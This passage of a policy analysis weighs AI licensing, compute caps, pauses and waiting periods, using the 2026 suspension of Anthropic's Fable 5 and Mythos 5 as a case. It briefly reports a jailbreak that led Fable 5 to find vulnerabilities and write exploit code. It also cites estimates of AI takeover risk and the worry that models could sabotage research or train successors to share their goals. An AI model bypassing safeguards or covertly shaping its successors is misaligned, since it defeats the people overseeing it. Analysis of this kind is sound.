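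Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that American stockbrokers must join and pay for. It writes rules, inspects firms and can expel them, and is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI body that only set common tests would impose a testing duty at most. If developers had to belong to the body to sell their models, and it could expel them, it would be a licensing authority largely paid for by the industry.

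China already has something close to a licence. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. This is legally a filing, but officials can withhold registration. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test a service with at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. By the end of 2024 the national internet regulator had registered 302 services.

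China's rules exempt research and products that companies do not offer to the public in China, so they delay release more than development. Chinese developers have advanced quickly under these rules, which suggests that a country can license public release and still compete. But the rules are only loosely comparable to a Western safety licence, because much of the Chinese assessment concerns political content, and a test for dangerous cyber or biological capabilities could take much longer.

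### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

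On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic would have to apply for each licence individually "until further notice", and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. He used an "is-informed letter", which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented.

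The order allowed Americans to keep using the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, which made it partly a restriction on development. Anthropic did not estimate the lost research in either of its statements on the suspension.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The administration says Anthropic failed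 to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak look harmless, and the government did not publish its own assessment.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for harmful requests, and says it blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which made the product slightly worse for customers. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to allow Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reports. His letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable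 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, about 18 days after switching it off.

The government's legal authority was open to challenge. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, letting a foreigner use a model may not count as "releasing" technology under the export rules, which traditionally concern things such as source code. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, and the government lifted the controls within weeks.

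The government also asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI complied but told the government such reviews were not sustainable. This was formally a request, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that displeased the Commerce Department.

### Did customers or governments go elsewhere?

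The suspension would have caused the quick form of leakage if it sent customers to foreign models already on sale. The best evidence that it did comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post that uses OpenRouter's traffic data, found that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the Fable 5 launch to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of GLM models, made by the Chinese developer Z.ai, rose from almost nothing to 6.7%. The post concludes that GLM took Anthropic's business.

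| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

The data do not support such a firm conclusion. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a strong and much cheaper model, on 16 June, and it would probably have won customers even without the suspension. MiniMax, a Chinese developer to which the American order did not apply, lost 4.3 percentage points of market share after the launch week, more than Anthropic's 3.1. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, also lost share. Anthropic's traffic fell only relative to an unusually busy launch week. In the week before the launch, it handled about 4.6 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), or 19.1% of the marketplace's total of about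 24 trillion. In the last week of June, with Fable 5 still switched off, Anthropic handled 5.6 trillion.

Spending data show no move away from Anthropic among American companies. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points in June to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share barely changed. Anthropic's share rose again in July to 43.5%. Only 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI used platforms that offer Chinese and open models in June, and 93.2% of those also paid Anthropic. These figures cover only American companies, although the order was aimed at foreigners. They also count any company that pays Anthropic any amount, so they would not show whether a company had halved its spending.

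Anthropic did lose some sales. Hammond reports that the company's revenue growth "took a hit" in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. At July's rate, 18 days of Fable 5 sales would have come to about $350 million, but some customers probably used Anthropic's older models instead. Hammond's sources say Fable 5 sold slowly after its return mainly because of its price and, to a lesser extent, political uncertainty.

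The suspension may have been too short and too early to make many large customers switch. *Total Recall*, by the consultancy Forrester, notes that most companies had not yet built anything important on the two models, which had been available for only three days. It advises companies not to rely on a single frontier model, but warns that replacing American models with European or Chinese ones would bring similar risks. In a Reuters article, Chen and Soni quote an analyst who expected developers to send some of their work to Chinese models rather than abandon American ones.

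Governments complained but seem to have had few alternatives. The order cut off the European Union, including its cybersecurity agency, and officials in Brussels asked the White House to restore access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called for alternatives that Washington could not switch off. The French developer Mistral got much attention as a result, but its chief executive conceded that it did not yet have the best models, according to The Next Web. There is no public evidence that any government moved its work from Anthropic to another supplier because of the order. Governments could still respond over several years by paying for models of their own, which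 would not appear in data from June.

The episode shows that the American government can take a leading model off the market within hours under existing law, at least when the model runs on the developer's own servers. It also shows that a rule aimed at foreigners can cut off domestic customers. It is much weaker evidence of how a standing licence would affect leakage. Developers would know about such a licence in advance and could plan their launches around it, but they would have to go through the process with every new model. They might also invest differently, and customers might choose suppliers with approval times in mind. The order gave nobody time to make those choices, because it was imposed on one company after launch, without warning, and lasted only 18 days. It was also designed to keep a model from foreigners, whereas a domestic safety licence would mainly control what people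 at home could use.

### The case for a licence and the case against

Of the rules in this section, only a licence lets a government stop a dangerous model before anyone outside the laboratory uses it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because acting after release is too late. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because customers used it through the company's servers, but Z.ai could not have recalled GLM-5.2 after publishing its weights.

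An American licence requirement could stop American companies, but not Chinese ones, from publishing a dangerous model. So licensing is most useful to a country whose developers are well ahead, because it can hold back capabilities that nobody else has. It achieves less if similar capabilities are already available, as Anthropic says was true of what the Amazon researchers found. Tests can also miss dangers. Researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 within days of its launch, despite thousands of hours of testing beforehand, though it was perhaps only a minor one.

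Licences can also benefit developers by settling whether they may sell a model. Anthropic involved government testers before the launch but still lost access to its market three days afterwards. A formal approval with rules for withdrawing it would have protected the company better than the voluntary tests did.

Critics of licensing worry about official discretion, and the June order is a good example. Without a review by other agencies, one official signed a letter that didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, and later reserved the right to change who could have access. Anthropic nevertheless argues that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. A law could require officials to publish criteria, give reasons and allow appeals, which would prevent much of what went wrong in June.

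A statute would still leave officials with difficult judgements, because developers and governments have no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. The jailbreak from June would probably score low on added capability if Anthropic's tests are right. Until regulators have a measure they trust, whether a model gets a licence will depend heavily on who decides.

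Another danger is capture, in which regulated companies come to control their regulator. Anthropic is drafting its scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and large developers could end up writing standards that suit their own products. Competitors could also use safety complaints against each other. Amazon, whose report led to the June order, sells its own AI models as well as Anthropic's, though there is no evidence that it acted for commercial reasons. Proponents of licensing can reply that weaker rules also risk capture. A government that relies on voluntary testing depends on developers' goodwill for access, whereas a licensing authority can demand access and, with public funding, hire its own experts.

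The harm from delay is easier to limit. A law could give testers 30 days to object, allow the release if they don't, and let trusted partners use the model in the meantime. A deadline protects developers from a slow regulator, but a dangerous model could go on sale because the testers ran out of time. The regulator would need enough staff and computing power to finish the tests on time, even when several developers submit models in the same month.

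## How do compute caps, waiting periods and pauses work?

Compute caps, waiting periods and pauses hold back AI progress in general, whether or not anyone has found a fault in a particular model. A licensing authority, by contrast, holds back a particular model until it is satisfied that the model is safe. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies drew attention to general limits by signing a letter about "pacing" AI research done by AI. According to IFP, a Washington policy institute, the letter asked the US government to support an international effort. A single country could also impose any of these limits on its own companies.

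The signatories believe that companies are close to automating AI research and that this would be dangerous. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.

### A fixed ceiling on training compute

Suppose a law turned the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 53 into a cap. A developer would have to keep each training run, including later fine-tuning, below that amount. It could still train as many smaller models as it liked, sell its existing ones and look for better training methods. The cap would not restrict developers that never planned such a large run.

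A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models each year, because developers can keep improving their methods. Capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples every year and developers without a cap would use four times as much compute every year, effective compute would grow threefold a year for a developer training at the cap and twelvefold for one without a cap.

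| | Training compute under the cap | Effective compute under the cap | Effective compute without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| After one year | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 12 × 10²⁶ |
| After two years | 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 144 × 10²⁶ |

After two years, the capped developer reaches a level it would otherwise have reached in about 11 months. The cap has delayed it by about 13 months, but its models have still improved. To stop effective compute from growing at all, the government would have to cut the ceiling by two-thirds every year, to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, and the law would then restrict many more developers. A government that wanted only to prevent sudden jumps could instead raise the ceiling gradually, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest.

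A cap on training runs also does not restrict most other work in a data centre. A developer could use its spare chips to run thousands of copies of an existing model as research assistants. The more research AI does, the more progress can continue under the cap.

### Pauses and shares of compute

A broader approach is to restrict how companies use all their compute. In August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which lists four options for the United States. The group calls them tentative and says it spent most of a week on them.

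| Option | What it restricts | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Any improvement in the capabilities of frontier models, including internal ones | Running existing models for customers |
| Minimum shares of compute | Capability research, which gets only what is left after 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Any research that fits in the remaining 5% |
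| Age limit | The use in AI research of models that finished training less than nine months ago | Training and selling new models |
| Maximum risk level | Work that raises a company's assessed risk above a limit | Progress that independent assessors judge safe enough |

The paper proposes starting with the simplest option and moving towards those that are harder to carry out well, but using either the shares or the age limit, not both.

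They see the pause as a stopgap. One way to impose it is to require companies to use all their compute for outside customers and leave idle whatever they cannot sell. A company can then keep earning money from its chips, so it mainly loses progress. It may not lose all of that progress, because its staff can still find cheaper ways to run models, and a company that expects a pause can generate training data beforehand and use it afterwards. A three-month pause might therefore set a developer back by less than three months.

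The minimum shares still allow some capability research. The main difficulty is defining safety research, because much of it also makes models more capable. To address this, the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this share for capability research would then pay the whole cost and give the benefits to its competitors. But a company may be reluctant to use its production code in experiments it has to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of 5%, allow some redactions and raise the share to 25% once the arrangement worked.

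They also propose closing two loopholes. Without further rules, an outside customer could use a company's models to generate training data and send it back, or the company could train on records of how customers use its products. The company would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on those records.

The paper models these shares from the point at which AI can fully automate software engineering. It assumes that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, so capability research would in effect get 10%. In the model, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The paper says it would be better to slow down later, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research.

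A percentage rule weakens further as developers get more chips. Suppose a developer used half its compute for capability research before the rule, and the rule cuts this to an effective 10%. If its total compute doubles every year, its research compute will return to the original amount in about two years and four months. The government could prevent this by raising the minimum shares as capabilities improve. The paper suggests tracking capabilities with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

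### Waiting periods

Under the AI Futures Project's age limit, a company could sell a new model immediately, but its own researchers would have to use older models for nine months. The project expects this to allow faster progress than the minimum shares while AI is relatively weak, and slower progress once it is more capable. The limit would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals, and the public would get to know each model before the company used it to build the next. But if one country adopted the limit alone, a foreign developer could buy access to the new model and use it for research that its maker could not yet do.

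Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a shorter wait. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The middle column of this table draws on the fuller description in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

| Principle | What the law would require | Closest kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
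| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally | Testing duty |
| Testing and auditing | Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones | Licensing |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators work inside companies with access like an employee's | A means of enforcing other rules |
| Speed limits | Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model helps to develop its successors | Waiting period |
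| Pacing the frontier | Companies meet safety thresholds before they advance further | Pause that applies until they meet the threshold |

The waiting period is the most specific of the limits on progress. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control. The wait would also give people time to study a model before it helped to build another. A qualified agency could extend the wait and, if the law set no limit on extensions, could turn it into something close to a pause on AI-assisted research. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it.

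Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, during which a newly trained model that advances the frontier may do safety research but may not work on future models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the gap between this and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

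Amodei's waiting period and the AI Futures Project's age limit are nearly the same rule. Both keep a model out of capability research until it reaches a minimum age, which is 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal and about 270 days in the AI Futures Project's. At Anthropic, the minimum is 14 days.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The ban would be an indefinite pause on AI above a certain level of capability. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), so these proposals have a better chance of a hearing than before, though the White House may still resist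 them.

### What a waiting period costs

During a waiting period, researchers continue to work with the previous model. They lose only the extra help that the new one would have given them. If research pace means the amount of progress made per day, the resulting delay is:

delay = length of wait × (1 − pace with the older model ÷ pace with the newest model)

If the two models are equally useful for research, the ratio is 1 and no time is lost. If the newest model doubles the pace, half the waiting time is lost. A pause reduces the pace to zero, so the whole period is lost. A waiting period therefore always loses less time than a full pause of the same length.

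The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR, a nonprofit that spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's test scores, computing and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The central estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

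METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, reports Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. With the earlier pace set at 1, the arithmetic is:

extra pace due to AI = 80% × (1.9 − 1) = 0.72

pace without that help = 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18

METR's estimate doesn't separate the newest model's contribution from that of the one before it. If each accounts for half of the 0.72, the pace with only the older model would be 1.54, and a 90-day wait would delay progress by about 17 days. If the older model contributed none of the 0.72, the pace would fall to 1.18 and the delay would be about 34 days.

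The table applies the formula to this estimate and to two invented cases, one where AI helps only a little and one where each new model doubles the pace.

| Case | Pace with the older model | Pace with the newest model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps a little | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1 day | 3 days | 4 days |
| Anthropic in October 2026, with the assumed split | 1.54 | 1.90 | 3 days | 11 days | 17 days |
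| Each model doubles the pace | 3 | 6 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Full pause, for comparison | 0 | Any | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |

The same rule therefore sets a developer back further as AI does more of the research, even if the length of the wait stays the same. This may already be starting to happen at Anthropic. In informal polls, staff using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research as a whole had sped up by the same amount, a 90-day wait would set the company back 45 days. But Anthropic's measured pace has risen far less than its employees' estimates of their productivity.

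The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Many of the tasks have clear answers, which ordinary research often lacks. IFP points out that, as of August 2026, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. Part of the difference may be that METR could include models the public has never seen. According to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

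Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

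The loss also depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. If all three had been subject to a 90-day wait, researchers in mid-October would only just have gained access to the July model and would still be waiting for the two newer ones. Because the waits would overlap, the loss would continue all year. At the October pace and with the same assumed split, it would be about 69 days a year, or more if researchers were two models behind instead of one.

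A slower pace also delays the next model and its contribution to AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, interrupting the process could delay development by much more than the table suggests, but it would also be much more valuable for safety. If the acceleration soon levels off, waiting will cause little delay and do little for safety. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about its age limit and hopes that people who doubt rapid self-improvement will accept the rule because they expect it to have little effect.

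### Limits tied to risk

The AI Futures Project would ideally regulate risk directly instead of compute or the age of models. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate how likely a company's work was to cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum for the average of their estimates. A company could advance quickly if it had strong evidence that doing so was safe. Unlike a rule about shares of compute, a limit on risk would also give the company a reason to choose a less efficient but safer design, or to withdraw a model that it caught trying to pass on its own goals.

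To illustrate, the authors suppose that at full speed it would take 18 months to get from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during an unrestricted transition at 75%. They think the risk limit might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and estimate that this means roughly 1% a month with three frontier companies. If each company ran that risk independently, the total would reach 40% after 17 months:

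1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%

However, the limit should make the transition last longer than 18 months. If it took 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. The paper offers its numbers only as an example and acknowledges that even 1% is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

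They also describe serious weaknesses in these assessments. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, because nobody could prove that a judgement was biased. Assessors who looked only at a company's near-term risk might give it too little credit for long-term safety research and overlook the danger that foreign developers would steal or copy its more capable models. Fixed shares of compute avoid much of the pressure and bias because they apply equally to every company and a breach is easier to prove.

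IFP proposes a milder form of conditional limit. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what level. If companies crossed a threshold, they would have incentives to move staff and compute from that research to serving customers, developing new uses of AI or making AI safer. Until then the limit would place no burden on them. IFP thinks capabilities could improve much faster than today even under such a limit.

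Conditional limits depend on someone deciding when a company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has defined one for itself, which it reaches when AI makes progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company said in its filing before going public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold. If a pause depended on such a threshold, a disagreement like this could affect months of progress.

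### Why the costs behave differently from those of disclosure

Disclosure costs are less of a burden for a larger company, but a pause delays every company by the same amount of time. The table compares the costs of disclosure and a pause for the large and small developers from the earlier example, which have training budgets of $25 billion and $200 million a year. It values a 90-day pause at 90 days of the training budget, which overstates the loss if companies can use their chips for something else.

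| Developer | Full disclosure and testing duties | Share of budget | 90-day pause | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $26 million | 0.1% | $6.2 billion | 25% |
| Small | $26 million | 13% | $49 million | 25% |

A developer can hire more staff to finish a safety report sooner, but it can't shorten a 90-day pause that way. If the government extends the pause to 180 days, the developer's loss doubles. A compute cap affects the largest developers most, because smaller ones may never reach it. A waiting period most hurts the company whose newest model improves most on its previous one, which is often the company the government most wants to slow down.

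A government can make disclosure cheaper while keeping most of the benefit, for example by accepting a report that a company has already written for another authority. It is harder to reduce the burden of a capability limit, because the limit works by slowing progress. But the government can still choose which activities to restrict. Companies under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares could earn money by selling more access to existing models, and exempting safety work from a waiting period would let researchers use the newest model to study its dangers.

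The starting date also matters. Researchers at the AI Futures Project are confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can replace all of a company's software engineers, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to impose strict limits now, because slowing down early mostly adds time with weaker models. But they would try out the rules immediately, beginning with 5% to 20% of compute for published safety research.

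## How much of a country's lead does each rule use up?

Lost time is a measure that suits both a reporting duty and a pause. A pause already comes in days or months, and a short formula converts compliance costs into the same unit. Suppose a rule uses up a share c of what a developer would have spent on training compute. The developer's next model is slightly weaker than planned, and the developer reaches the planned level a little later, once ordinary growth has replaced the missing compute. If effective compute grows G-fold a year, then:

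delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − c)) ÷ ln(G)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If G is 15, a cost of 1% delays a developer by 0.01005 ÷ 2.708 = 0.0037 years, or about 1.4 days. A cost of 2% delays it by 2.7 days, and a cost of 10% by 14 days.

### How much the growth rates matter

The figure of 15 is based on the assumption that training compute grows fivefold a year while algorithms become three times as efficient. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four to five times a year. Another 2024 study, partly by Epoch researchers, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a gain of almost three times a year. The halving time could plausibly have been anywhere from five to 14 months, which would put the annual gain between 1.8 and 5.3 times.

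| Yearly growth in compute and in algorithms | G | Delay from a 1% cost | From 2% | From 10% | Loss from freezing training compute for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× and 1.8× | 7.2 | 1.9 days | 3.7 days | 19 days | 8.4 months |
| 5× and 3× | 15 | 1.4 days | 2.7 days | 14 days | 7.1 months |
| 5× and 5.3× | 26.5 | 1.1 days | 2.3 days | 12 days | 5.9 months |

On any of these assumptions, the 1% that laboratory staff suggested for disclosure and testing would shorten the country's lead by a day or two. If the true figure were 10%, the lead would shrink by two or three weeks.

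A developer that spends 1% on compliance every year stays 1.4 days behind where it would have been, and this delay doesn't grow, because the developer always trains with 99% of the compute it would otherwise have. It would fall further behind only if compliance also slowed its research. If 1% less compute for experiments made algorithmic progress 1% slower, the developer would fall another 1.5 days behind each year.

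The formula covers only money that would have paid for compute. If paperwork delayed the start of a training run by a week, the developer could lose the whole week, five times what it loses from the 1%.

### Freezing compute and stopping altogether

The last column of the table assumes that developers may not use more compute for training than they did at the start of the year, but can keep improving their algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient over the year, developers make ln(3) ÷ ln(15) = 41% of a normal year's progress. They lose the other 59%, or about seven months, compared with all 12 months in a full pause.

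The estimated loss of seven months is probably too low, because better algorithms come partly from experiments that need compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes this argument for export controls on chips, saying that a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so finds more improvements. If the freeze halved the rate of algorithmic progress, the loss would rise from seven months to almost ten. The loss depends on what the law freezes. A cap on single training runs leaves the rest of a developer's chips free for experiments, so the loss stays near seven months, while a freeze on all research compute would cause a larger loss.

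A freeze also uses up less of a country's lead if training compute would have grown slowly anyway, because the developer gives up less growth. If a shortage of chips or electricity meant that compute could only double each year, a year's freeze would use up 4.6 months of the lead.

### How large is the American lead?

Most estimates of a national lead in AI compare the United States with China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capabilities at four to eight months. Amodei puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. His view has changed little since January 2025, when he judged in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In May 2026, his company,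 Anthropic, said only that American models were "at least several months ahead".

Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by only about three months on average. The open-weight lag is an imperfect guide to China's position because Meta, an American company, published some of the strongest open models for years. It is also becoming a worse guide because, as Anthropic points out, Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models proprietary.

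In a 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates a longer lead of one to two years, based on his reckoning that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. With G at 15, the formula gives ten months for the same advantage. The lead in models is probably shorter than the lead in compute because Chinese developers copy some American advances, and Alexander also thinks they do so quickly.

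The estimates differ for other reasons too. Comparisons of public models miss whatever American companies have trained but not released. Benchmarks can also make a copied model look better than it is. In a White House memo reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the presidential adviser Michael Kratsios warned that such models may match the originals only on select benchmarks. Matching a leader is also easier than replacing it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further itself.

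The next table shows how much of a six-month or 12-month lead each rule would use up if rivals kept to their usual pace.

| Rule | Progress lost in the first year | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing, at 1% of training costs | 1.4 days | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| The same with audits and chip verification, at 2% | 2.7 days | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| The same, if the true cost is 10% | 14 days | 8% | 4% |
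| Licence that holds up training for 30 days | 30 days | 16% | 8% |
| 90-day waiting period for every new model, at Anthropic's pace in October 2026 | 69 days | 38% | 19% |
| Three-month pause | 3 months | 50% | 25% |
| One-year freeze on training compute | 7 months | 119% | 59% |
| One-year pause | 12 months | 200% | 100% |

The table leaves out licences to release a model because researchers can keep working while they wait for approval. The waiting period uses up a moderate amount of the lead in the first year but, unlike a compliance cost, the loss accumulates from year to year. At 69 days a year, it would use up a six-month lead in a little over two and a half years, and sooner if AI came to do more of the research.

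### Would a limit at home also slow rivals?

The shares in the table are too high if rivals depend on the leader for part of their progress. The AI Futures Project argues that they do, because if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced algorithms and models to steal. This would be negative leakage, a fall in activity abroad caused by a limit at home.

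The project's own estimates imply how large the effect could be. It thinks that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, although the lead is only four to eight months. A rival that takes 12 months to cover that distance is moving at a third to two-thirds of its normal speed:

rival's speed during the halt = lead ÷ time to catch up = 4 ÷ 12 to 8 ÷ 12

In that year the United States would give up 12 months of progress and China between four and eight. Measured in months of progress, the leakage rate would be between −33% and −67%, and each month of the halt would shorten the lead by 10 to 20 days instead of 30. But the project does not show how it arrived at a year, and the whole calculation depends on that number.

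Chinese developers copy a great deal, mainly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it makes their development significantly faster and cheaper.

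The copying happens soon after American releases. By mid-2026, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable to train Kimi K3, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. If so, Claude Fable was helping a Chinese competitor within about three months of Anthropic first releasing it in June.

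American companies had made similar accusations in February. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese companies were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy its models, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee in April.

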